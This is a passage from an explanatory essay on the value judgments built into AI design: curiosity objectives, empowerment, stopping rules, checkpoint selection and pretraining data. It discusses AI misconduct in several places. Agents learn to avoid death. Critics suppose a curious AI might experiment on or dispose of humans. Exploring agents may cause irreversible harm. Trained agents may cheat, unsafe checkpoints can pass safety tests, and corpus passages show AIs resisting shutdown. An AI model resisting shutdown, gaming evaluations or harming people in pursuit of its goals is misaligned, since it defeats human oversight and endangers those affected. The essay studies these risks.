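The agents also learned to avoid dying, although survival earned no reward. The researchers had removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so death only sent an agent back to the start, which it could already predict well. This is a small experimental example of an agent staying alive to serve another aim.

Burda and colleagues suggest that following curiosity often raises the game score because game designers arrange levels to draw players onwards. In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than random ones. Good results in games are therefore weak evidence of how curiosity will work in environments that nobody designed to reward exploration.

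To test the television problem, the researchers built a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents without curiosity never found it, while agents that were also rewarded for prediction errors usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random, so the agent could always produce another unpredictable picture. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the reward after a long time.

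The trap does not require true randomness. Burda and colleagues point out that a perfectly regular world can look just as noisy to an agent with too simple a model or too limited a view. A designer who chooses a small network therefore influences which parts of the world hold the agent's attention.

The choice of representation matters too. One of the tested methods keeps the features of the screen that help to identify the agent's last action. This filters out some noise but may discard important things the agent cannot affect, so an agent built this way might take no interest in the stars, for example.

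### Rewarding progress

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the first proposed remedy to another of Schmidhuber's 1991 papers, which rewards prediction errors that shrink over time. Static never becomes more predictable, so it soon stops earning a reward. Schmidhuber later developed this idea into compression progress, which rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of what it has already observed. For example, an agent that has recorded the planets' positions for years can replace a long table with a law of motion and a few starting values. *AIXIjs* compares this kind of curiosity to the Shannon agent, although the two respond differently to static, which remains surprising but can never be compressed.

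Schmidhuber has suggested that compression progress accounts for much of what people value in science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected that an agent could get far more compression progress from a machine that displays encrypted data and then reveals the key. If the machine encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key, the result looks random, so the agent needs about a million bits to record it. Once the agent has the key, it needs only the key and a short decryption program, so it has made nearly a million bits of progress. The machine can repeat this with a new key. The objection seems right about an agent that maximises compression progress without limit, since no discovery in physics could yield as much as such a machine, but it is not an argument against using compression progress as a modest bonus in training.

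Recent methods still use versions of these ideas. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) introduces Learning Progress Monitoring, which rewards improvement in the agent's model and draws on evidence that people monitor their own learning progress when they explore. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, use an ensemble, which is a group of models trained separately to predict the same thing. For something learnable but unfamiliar, the models make different predictions. For static, they all learn to predict the same average picture, so they agree. The reward for each step of a planned route is

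log(disagreement + noise level − overlap with earlier steps).

The last term stops the agent from earning full credit for asking the same question twice.

This method was the only one in the top group on all twelve tasks, five of which had a noisy television added. In the noisy maze tasks, methods without an ensemble almost never succeeded. But in one maze without the television, a rival method did about twice as well as this one.

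These methods largely solve the television problem in small simulated worlds. However, the agent still plans only about 15 steps ahead, and its curiosity depends on how much the models' predictions differ about a compressed summary of the scene that another network has learned. The agent therefore cannot be curious about a difference that the summary leaves out.

### Would a curious AI keep people alive?

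When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he proposed making a very powerful AI safe by making it curious. He objected to programming morality into an AI because "you have to ask whose morality". He wanted an AI that was "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking" and expected it to be on humanity's side because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. Scott Alexander quotes and criticises the proposal in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

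Critics have attacked all three assumptions behind the argument: that developers can give an AI this goal, that the AI would then find people interesting, and that it would treat them well as a result.

On the first, Alexander points out that training rewards behaviour, and that many goals can produce the same behaviour. An AI that uncovers Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons might be curious in the way people are. Or it might want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which it could achieve most easily by emptying it. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares make the same general criticism in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after the company told it not to avoid politically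 incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated".

The Grok episode is good evidence that instructions to a language model can have effects its developer did not want. Grok was never a maximally curious AI, so we can learn little from the episode about what such an AI would do.

Even if developers could give an AI exactly the curiosity they intended, Alexander doubts that it would find people the most interesting subject. Random noise is more complex than people by some formal definitions, and after a thousand years of studying humans, the AI might find intelligent lizards more interesting. If fingerprints were the least predictable thing about us, it might grow human fingers in vats.

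The noise objection applies to the Shannon agent but not to the KL agent, which is rewarded for learning and so gains nothing from static. An empty solar system would not attract the KL agent either, since there would be little left to learn. The fingerprint objection is harder to answer. How much a KL agent can learn from fingers or from food depends on its hypotheses about each, so a designer who wants it to care about the right things has to choose those hypotheses with that result in mind. The designer then has to decide whose sense of what is interesting to use, which is a similar problem to Musk's question of whose morality to program.

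The third assumption is the weakest. Alexander notes that scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity seldom benefits the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more informative than happiness, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people and run simulations instead of leaving society intact. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that happy, healthy, free people are an inefficient use of resources for producing truths. Musk's comparison between Earth and Mars doesn't resolve this problem, because the AI would compare a free humanity with every other use of the same matter and energy.

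The mathematics of information gain supports the worry that the AI would lose interest in humanity. If the KL agent starts with 100 bits of uncertainty about humanity, it can expect to gain at most 100 bits by studying people, however long it studies them. People's new inventions may not sustain its interest, because a new song is worth something to this agent only if it helps to decide between hypotheses. If the agent's best theory of music already treats the song as one of many that might have been written, hearing it yields almost no information gain.

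A long horizon may not protect people either. Suppose that watching people teaches the agent 1 bit in the first year and 10% less in each later year. Watching them for ever then teaches it 10 bits in total, even with no discounting. If destructive experiments would teach it 15 bits at once, it prefers them at every discount factor. These numbers are invented, and undisturbed observation could teach it more. But the conclusion that people would be safe depends on such numbers, and Musk's argument includes no reason to expect favourable ones.

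Alexander also disputes the suggestion that curiosity spares anyone from choosing the AI's goal. Musk would still be choosing it, but he could not reverse the choice, whereas he could tell an AI that followed orders to be curious and later tell it to stop.

### Measuring options

Empowerment rewards an agent for what it can do rather than what it can find out. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compared empowerment with information gain, a curiosity objective, in simulated worlds. Information gain improved exploration in predictable worlds but worked less well in random ones, and combining the two objectives generally worked at least as well as using either alone.

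Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. In a state *s*, it is

empowerment(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*_T | *s*).

Here *A* is a sequence of actions, *S*_T is the state *T* steps later, and *I* is their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the actions reveals about the resulting state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random. If every action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in *T* steps.

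Suppose eight buttons each lead to a different room. An agent that can press one of them has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If every button instead leads to one of the eight rooms at random, the agent can still end up in any of them but has no control over which, so its empowerment is 0. A television showing static also provides no empowerment, but one with eight channels and a working remote control provides the same 3 bits as the rooms, as long as the designer counts the picture on the screen as part of the state.

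An agent that maximises its own empowerment seeks control over its surroundings by definition. The theorems about keeping options open reach a similar conclusion about agents with other goals, but only under certain assumptions. A more cautious design maximises the empowerment of the person the agent is meant to help. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) calls this approach goal-agnostic because the assistant never has to work out what the person wants. The assistant clears the way to as many places as possible and lets the person choose one.

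This differs from the goal agnosticism defined in the *FAQ*. The assistant does not know the person's goal, but it has a goal of its own, because it ranks states by how many options the person has and acts on that ranking.

Du and colleagues tested the idea in a grid where a simulated person is trapped by heavy blocks and an assistant can free them. They compared it with goal inference, where the assistant guesses the person's destination from their movements. Each figure below comes from 100 trials with the person trapped in the centre, and average steps are calculated from successful trials only.

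| Method | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clues. Empowerment avoided this because blocking a space removes one of the person's options, but it was slower. In a separate study with real people steering a simulated spacecraft, an approximation to empowerment raised their success rate. These results are good reasons to use empowerment when an assistant cannot guess what someone wants.

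The designer still has to choose how many steps ahead to count, and this choice can greatly affect what the assistant does. Suppose a person in a long corridor can move one space left or right, or stay put, at each step. Within three steps they can reach seven spaces, so their empowerment is log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. If someone builds a wall four steps away on each side, the person can still reach the same seven spaces in three steps, so an assistant with a three-step horizon would be indifferent to imprisoning them this way. With a horizon of ten steps, the walls cut the person's empowerment from log₂ 21 = 4.39 bits to 2.81.

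The description of the state also matters. If it records only where people are, then taking away someone's telephone doesn't reduce their measured empowerment. In their grid experiment, Du and colleagues counted the positions of the blocks as well as the person's.

For the spacecraft they used a measure that is easier to compute, the variance of the positions reached in random simulated flights. Variance increases as outcomes get farther apart. Two possible positions at −10 and 10 have a variance of 100, while ten positions spaced evenly from −4.5 to 4.5 have a variance of 8.25, although they offer five times as many options. Variance may suit a spacecraft, but for a person choosing between careers it would favour two extreme choices over ten moderate ones.

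### One person's options at another's expense

Somebody also has to decide whose options count. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to a bystander when an assistant serves only one user. Their test worlds are grids of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goal and get a new one after reaching it.

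The researchers measured empowerment over three steps, using random actions instead of searching for the maximum. They added up the bystander's discounted empowerment over an episode, first with an assistant that acted at random and then with the trained assistant. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the total was lower with the trained assistant. They ran this comparison in 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities, both for an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment and for one that pursued the user's inferred goal.

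| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered by an empowerment-maximiser | Bystander disempowered by a goal-inferring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Under their definition, any drop counts, however small, so an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander could score around 50% by chance. Most of these rates are therefore weak evidence of systematic harm, but the 96% rate is stronger evidence. The gap between 27% and 96% shows how much the objective matters when the assistant is powerful.

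Yang and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander. The empowerment-maximiser calculates the user's options on the assumption that the bystander moves at random, so it already allows for those movements and has less reason to stop them. If this is right, the bystander's freedom depended partly on a simplifying assumption used to calculate the user's options.

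In one of the worst layouts, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it there because removing it never helped the user.

Whether that second case counts as harm depends on the baseline. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander by accident, so leaving the box in place looks like a loss by comparison. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander has lost nothing. People disagree about whether failing to help someone harms them, and choosing a baseline here means taking a side in advance.

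As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 110 other layouts. The ordinary empowerment-maximiser had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals overall, but the user reached significantly fewer.

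The sum gives both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. The sum also ignores how the options are divided, so giving each person 3 bits scores the same as giving the user 5 and the bystander 1. A designer who prefers the equal split could maximise the smaller of the two numbers instead, but the assistant would then refuse the user any number of extra options if providing them left the worse-off person with even one fewer.

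## Stopping rules and when evidence counts as enough

A stopping rule determines when an inquiry, such as an experiment, an agent's exploration or a training run, ends. Almost any inquiry could go on a little longer, and whoever picks the rule also decides which mistakes are likely to remain.

The statistician Abraham Wald devised a stopping rule for choosing between two hypotheses. After each observation, the investigator works out the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the data so far if the new hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if the old one is. The investigator keeps collecting data until the ratio passes one of two thresholds:

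accept the new hypothesis at (1 − *β*)/*α* or above

accept the old hypothesis at *β*/(1 − *α*) or below.

Here *α* is the tolerated rate of false positives, in which the investigator accepts the new hypothesis although the old one is true, and *β* is the tolerated rate of the opposite error. If both are 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. Lowering *α* to 0.1% while keeping *β* at 5% raises the upper threshold to 950 and barely changes the lower one.

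The rule works because any run of data that reaches the upper threshold of 19 is at least 19 times as probable under the new hypothesis as under the old one. If the new hypothesis is true, the data reach that threshold about 95% of the time, so they reach it at most about 5% of the time if the old one is true.

Suppose a trial tests whether a drug cures three quarters of patients or only half, like the standard treatment. Each cure multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each failure halves it. Eight cures in a row end the trial if the threshold is 19, but a threshold of 950 requires seventeen. If the drug cures three quarters of patients, the trial needs about 20 patients on average with the lower threshold and about 49 with the higher one.

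People have to choose the tolerated error rates because the data do not supply them. In Wald (1945), *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, the investigator decides which risks of a wrong decision are acceptable. A stricter threshold protects patients from a useless drug but makes them wait longer for a good one, and data on cures cannot settle how to weigh one against the other.

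### Does a scientist have to accept anything?

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that all of science involves such choices. The argument has four premises:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
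4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

It follows that scientists make value judgments as part of their scientific work. Rudner points out that we would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also asks how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction before they tested it.

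Rudner thought earlier arguments for the same conclusion were too weak. One was that choosing which problem to study is a value judgment, but a critic can reply that this choice comes before the science begins. An advocate of neutral prediction can say the same about the hospital's choice between displaying the chance of admission and the chance of death. The argument about acceptance is harder to dismiss this way because it concerns how an inquiry ends.

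In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The hypothesis is the same whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, so a scientist's decision to accept or reject it once and for all will not suit every use.

Suppose the evidence makes the batch of vaccine 99% likely to be safe. A vet who thinks that infecting a monkey is 20 times as bad as protecting it is good should use the vaccine if it is more than 20/21, or 95.2%, likely to be safe. A doctor who thinks that infecting a child is 1,000 times as bad as protecting one is good needs it to be 99.9% likely to be safe. If the scientist reports the 99% figure, the vet can use the vaccine and the doctor can refuse it. Applying the doctor's standard to everyone would deprive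 the monkeys of a vaccine worth giving them.

This is also the main defence of a pure predictor, which leaves the decision to people. Jeffrey admitted that this view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, would be hard to put into practice, and looks little like actual science. For example, textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without a probability.

Rudner had anticipated this defence. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis is 99% probable has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 99%. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses of that kind either, though he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest.

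Taken literally, the objection fails against a machine. A thermometer can show 20 degrees, and a neural network can output 0.99, without accepting any hypothesis about its own accuracy. But somebody has to judge that the thermometer is accurate enough to use. Jeffrey comes close to this point in a footnote about the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap treated how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis as a matter of logic, but somebody must first choose the function that calculates this support, and Carnap called that choice a practical decision.

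That decision is like choosing a prior, and it can change the report a great deal. Data with a likelihood ratio of 19 make a hypothesis 95% probable if its prior probability was 50%, but only 16% probable if it was 1%.

### Choices made before there is a probability to report

Scientists also have to settle uncertain questions before they can calculate a probability. The philosopher Carl Hempel used the term inductive risk for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that researchers run similar risks when they choose a method, record data and interpret results.

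One of her examples is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the number of liver tumours in the female rats. Pathologists examined the same microscope slides at least three times, in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and reached different counts. In 1990 seven pathologists using a new classification system still could not agree, so they voted.

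A pathologist who classifies borderline growths as harmless may leave the public exposed, while classifying them as cancerous may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would often help, but here the higher doses had visibly poisoned the livers, which could reveal the dose. After the 1990 reading, Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxin.

The study also could not show whether low doses were safe, because it had only 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, there would be a 60% chance of no extra cancers among the 50. Researchers therefore had to assume either that dioxin has a threshold below which it is safe or that it doesn't. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than those in countries that did not, such as the United States.

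A neural network trained on these slides would depend on which reading its developers used as labels. Its predictions could match the 1990 reading perfectly and still be wrong about how many rats had cancer.

Gregor Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, answers that scientists can avoid choosing one reading by repeating the analysis with every reading, with and without a safe threshold, and reporting the range of results. They can also make conditional claims about what follows if a threshold exists. Unlike Jeffrey, Betz allows scientists to express uncertainty without probabilities. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and his motive is democratic, since he wants legitimate institutions rather than a handful of experts to set a society's goals.

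Douglas objects that the reported range might itself be wrong, and that it takes a moral judgment to decide this doubt is too small to matter. Betz thinks scientists can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, which is plausible, but a weaker claim is less useful. If errors follow a bell curve, a range with a 99.9% chance of containing the truth is twice as wide as one with a 90% chance. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that no formal method lets scientists escape such trade-offs.

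The required form of a report can also force a choice. Katie Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for advisers partly for this reason. For example, the IPCC calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is at least 66%. An adviser who can only place the probability between 60% and 70% has to decide whether to use the word. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* makes a similar argument in reply to Betz, that the panel still has to translate its claims.

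Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that this line of criticism shows only that science is fallible. They note that a significance threshold helps scientists decide whether data show a real effect, while accepting a theory takes many kinds of evidence. They also think that bringing in social values would make disagreements harder to resolve, because people have no shared way to settle disputes about those values. Their argument is persuasive for theories that can wait for more evidence, but it is less useful when a hospital has to choose a treatment this week.

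The dispute is about the first premise, that someone has to accept something uncertain. Jeffrey seems right that a predictor doesn't have to accept anything, so the argument gives no reason to think that the predictor has preferences. Its developers do, however, have to accept that the labels are good enough for training and that the finished system is accurate enough to release. Even if they attach error bars to every forecast, they still either release the system or don't. Similarly, the skater in Jeffrey's own example may be only 80% sure of the ice, but will either fall in or not. Anyone who uses forecasts to block dangerous actions, as in LawZero's Scientist AI, also has to decide how much risk is too much.

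Researchers face inductive risk again when they interpret a model's test scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to predict how families' lives would turn out. Even the best models did poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude from this that life outcomes are hard to predict, governments may make less effective policies, but if they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may spend money on algorithms that fail the people they are meant to help. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats the poor scores as an important caution against such algorithms and acknowledges that weighing the two risks involves value judgments.

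### An agent that has to try everything

An exploring agent can cause harm by collecting evidence. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that an agent can never stop exploring if it has an attractive guarantee called asymptotic optimality. This guarantee means that in every computable environment, the agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from wherever it has ended up.

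The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an agent opens a certain valve a hundred times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. Another environment could be identical except that opening the valve for the 101st time brings the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it also stops after a hundred openings in the second one and misses the reward, which breaks the guarantee. The agent must therefore keep returning to every course of action that a computable rule can describe, however long the sequence of steps.

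If each opening of the valve has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving 500 openings is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and that chance falls towards zero as the openings continue.

The theorem covers any event that would show up in the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually runs out of recognisable opportunities to cause it with more than some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

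The theorem assumes that there is "no heaven", meaning that the agent's prospects in its actual environment never come close to receiving maximum reward forever. An agent whose prospects did come close could safely stop looking for anything better. The three best-known agents with the guarantee try everything even without this assumption. A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers agents whose performance becomes optimal only on average over time.

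The result concerns unlimited time and doesn't establish when the disaster would happen, so an agent might do useful work for a long time first. It also applies only to agents with the guarantee, which nearly all practical agents lack. But it covers much more than the agent's own safety. If a designer gives an agent this guarantee and leaves it able to drain a lake, the agent will eventually do so unless it loses the opportunity.

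Exploring less and less often does not avoid the problem. In an earlier paper, Cohen and colleagues described Inq, an agent that has the guarantee even though its chance of exploring falls towards zero as it runs out of things to learn. An agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* explores only about 14 times on average in the first million steps, but it never stops exploring, and the total grows without limit. If the probability is 1/*t*² instead, the agent explores fewer than twice on average in its whole life, so it eventually stops and loses the guarantee.

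An agent whose exploration is permanently limited will therefore miss the best available future in some computable environments, and it cannot tell from its observations whether it is in one of them. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

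### What makes it reasonable to stop

AIXI, the ideal agent that maximises expected reward under a universal prior, lacks the guarantee and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable and illustrate it with a simplified agent that has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The risky action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% prior probability that it gives 0 forever.

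With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent does better by trying the risky action once at the start. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever succeed falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is worthwhile only if it has at least a 9% chance of success, so the agent gives up for good.

A more patient agent with the same beliefs but a discount factor of 0.999 would instead try the risky action again, rather than give up, once the chance that it has started to yield a higher reward passes 0.1%. This happens at step 112. Such a small chance is enough because the agent counts the higher reward over a much longer period. The designer's choice of discount factor therefore also determines when the agent has enough evidence to stop.

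Researchers have proposed many ways for an agent to explore more safely, such as practising in a simulation, giving extra weight to bad outcomes, or taking only actions that it can probably reverse. These methods require someone to decide how realistic the simulation must be, how much extra weight to give, or how likely it must be that the agent can reverse an action. Someone also has to decide what counts as reversible, since an agent that drains a lake can return to where it started without being able to bring back the fish it killed.

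Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It lets a mentor, such as a human expert, choose the next action when it expects to learn enough from doing so. Otherwise it takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. They prove that, if its horizon doesn't keep growing, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

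The test of Mentee used a grid of 100 squares, some of which contained traps that gave a penalty of 30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

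The mentor in the test knows every trap, which is a large advantage, so the test gives little evidence of how Mentee would do with a fallible one. Mentee can also fall into a trap while pursuing reward, and Cohen and colleagues claim only that its exploration is as safe as its mentor.

The design leaves some value judgments to people. Cohen and colleagues set Mentee to ask for help whenever it could gain at least 10 bits of information, a threshold that reflects a judgment about how much information justifies taking the mentor's time. Someone also has to choose the mentor, whose sense of danger determines what the agent tries. A mentor hired to protect the equipment might let the agent drain a lake. The researchers compare the arrangement to parents letting their children risk a broken arm but not a broken neck.

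### When to stop training

Developers also have to decide when to end training. They usually hold back some examples as validation data and measure the model's loss on them. Loss is the score that training is designed to lower. The validation loss often falls at first, then rises as the model begins to memorise its training examples. With early stopping, developers end training when the validation loss has not improved for a set number of checks, called the patience.

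Suppose the validation loss is 2.10, 2.05, 2.06, 2.07 and 2.01 at five successive checks. With a patience of two, training stops at the fourth check and the developer keeps the model that scored 2.05. With a patience of three, training continues and reaches 2.01.

Developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and choose one to release. If they care only about average loss and have enough validation data, the data can tell them which checkpoint is best. Average loss can hide large differences, however. Suppose 1% of a hospital's scans show a rare disease, and two checkpoints have these log losses, where lower is better:

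| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary scans (99%) | 0.200 | 0.205 |
| Loss on rare-disease scans (1%) | 1.000 | 0.505 |
| Average loss | 0.208 | 0.208 |

A loss of 1.000 corresponds to giving the correct diagnosis a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.505 corresponds to 60%. Checkpoint B is therefore much better for patients with the rare disease and very slightly worse for everyone else. The two checkpoints tie on average loss, so the choice might depend on which one the software saved first. A developer can break the tie by looking at rare cases, but has to decide which ones.

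Behaviour that the validation data don't cover can differ even more. For example, a developer who checked Hudson's forecasters only on the chosen actions would have missed the decline in their other forecasts, and so would have had no reason to prefer an earlier checkpoint.

Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 add evidence about choosing models by a single score and about the length of training, although they did not compare models with equal losses. In Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment, a developer who kept the model with the higher measured reward would have rejected the one trained with MONA, which wrote better code.

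Heath's best agent with learned approval never cheated, but its training was very short. A compute budget, the amount of processing a developer will pay for, can end training just as early. A test at that point would find no cheating, but the agent might start to cheat if it were trained for longer.

Testing many checkpoints also raises the chance that an unsafe one passes. Suppose a safety test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models, and a developer tests up to 20 unsafe checkpoints, stopping when one passes. If the test's errors are independent, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. To keep that chance at 5%, the test could pass only about 0.26% of unsafe models. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so the errors are probably not independent and the real risk is likely to be below 64%. But a customer who learns only that the released model passed can't tell how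 many checkpoints failed before it.

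## Choosing the text for self-supervised pretraining

Every checkpoint in a training run learns from the same corpus, the text that the developer collects before training begins. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) point out that alignment research has concentrated on post-training and assumed that pretraining produces a "relatively neutral substrate". The mathematics of pretraining gives a reason to doubt that assumption.

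### What next-token prediction rewards

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in the corpus, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that position is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it assigned to the token that comes next. Training lowers the average of these losses, called the cross-entropy loss. This is the log score for forecasts with its sign reversed.

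Suppose some opening words appear many times in the corpus, and token *x* follows them in a share *p*(*x*) of cases. The model's average loss there is

−Σ *p*(*x*) ln *q*(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) ln *p*(*x*) + KL(*p*‖*q*).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the corpus's frequencies and the model's probabilities, which is zero only when the two match. The ideal model therefore reproduces the distribution of the corpus.

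A corpus might contain 200 passages in which an AI learns that its operators are about to shut it down. The AI resists in 150 of them and accepts in 50. A model that gives resistance a probability of 75% has an average loss of 0.56 on this choice. A model that gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.65, so training pushes the model towards 75%. If the developer removes half of the passages that show resistance, 75 of the remaining 125 show it, and the probability with the lowest loss falls to 60%.

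Each model would predict its own corpus perfectly, so we cannot use the loss to decide which corpus is right. This is why Fornasiere and colleagues say only that such a model has no goals relative to its corpus. Whoever removed the passages made a value judgment, although the model need not prefer anything. But if post-training turns the model into an agent that acts out the continuation it predicts is most likely, that person's judgment can become the agent's preference.

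The argument is limited because the 75% is an average over all the passages, and a good model will assign resistance a higher probability in a thriller than in a maintenance manual. The loss also doesn't cover situations absent from the corpus. If a bank's AI assistant reads an email about its own replacement, its response depends on how the network generalises from other text, which researchers can learn only through experiments.

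### From the web to a corpus

Most corpora begin with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and developers add books, computer code and reference works. They choose these sources largely for their size, cost and legal availability. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4, which Google had built from a 2019 crawl. They estimated that 51% of its pages came from servers in the United States. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted only 3.4% as many. A server's location is an imperfect guide to where an author lives, but the gap is very large.

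Developers next decide how much text to take from each language. C4 kept only pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English, and about 93% of the words in the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, were English. Developers usually justify such shares by pointing to the languages their customers and tests use. A model has limited capacity, and training uses most of it on the languages that contribute most to the loss. An ideal predictor, without that limit, would continue a Hindi prompt according to the Hindi text it had seen, however little there was.

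Blocklists then remove pages that contain forbidden words. They take little computation and reduce the amount of obscene text, but they remove a page regardless of how it uses the word. C4's makers removed every page containing any word from a public list of obscene terms. Dodge and colleagues clustered a sample of the removed pages by topic, and only 31% of the pages fell into largely sexual clusters. Others dealt with subjects such as medicine, science and law. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% in White American English.

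Quality classifiers score each remaining page. GPT-3's developers trained theirs to distinguish sources they trusted, including Wikipedia and books, from ordinary web pages, so "quality" meant resemblance to the trusted sources. They kept a page that scored *s*, between 0 and 1, with probability (2 − *s*)^−9. A page that scored 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, and one that scored 0.5 had a less than 3% chance.

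Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested whom this favours in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They rebuilt the filter and used it to score about 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher. The scores did not track the reliability of news sites or literary prizes, so the filter was not simply detecting accuracy or good writing.

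Deduplication removes repeated text, mainly to save computation and stop the model from memorising passages. It also determines whether a text that a thousand websites copied counts once or a thousand times. Suppose a dataset has 150 passages in which an AI resists shutdown and 50 in which it accepts shutdown, and 100 of the 150 are copies of one film synopsis. Keeping only one copy leaves 51 passages that show resistance, so their share falls from 75% to about 50%, although nobody set out to change how the model portrays AI.

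Finally, mixture weights determine how often the model trains on each source. GPT-3 trained on its Wikipedia text about 3.4 times on average, but on less than half of its much larger collection of web pages. In the shutdown example, if fiction supplies 140 of the 150 passages showing resistance and 10 of the 50 showing acceptance, and non-fiction supplies the rest, doubling the weight of non-fiction lowers the ideal figure from 75% to 64%.

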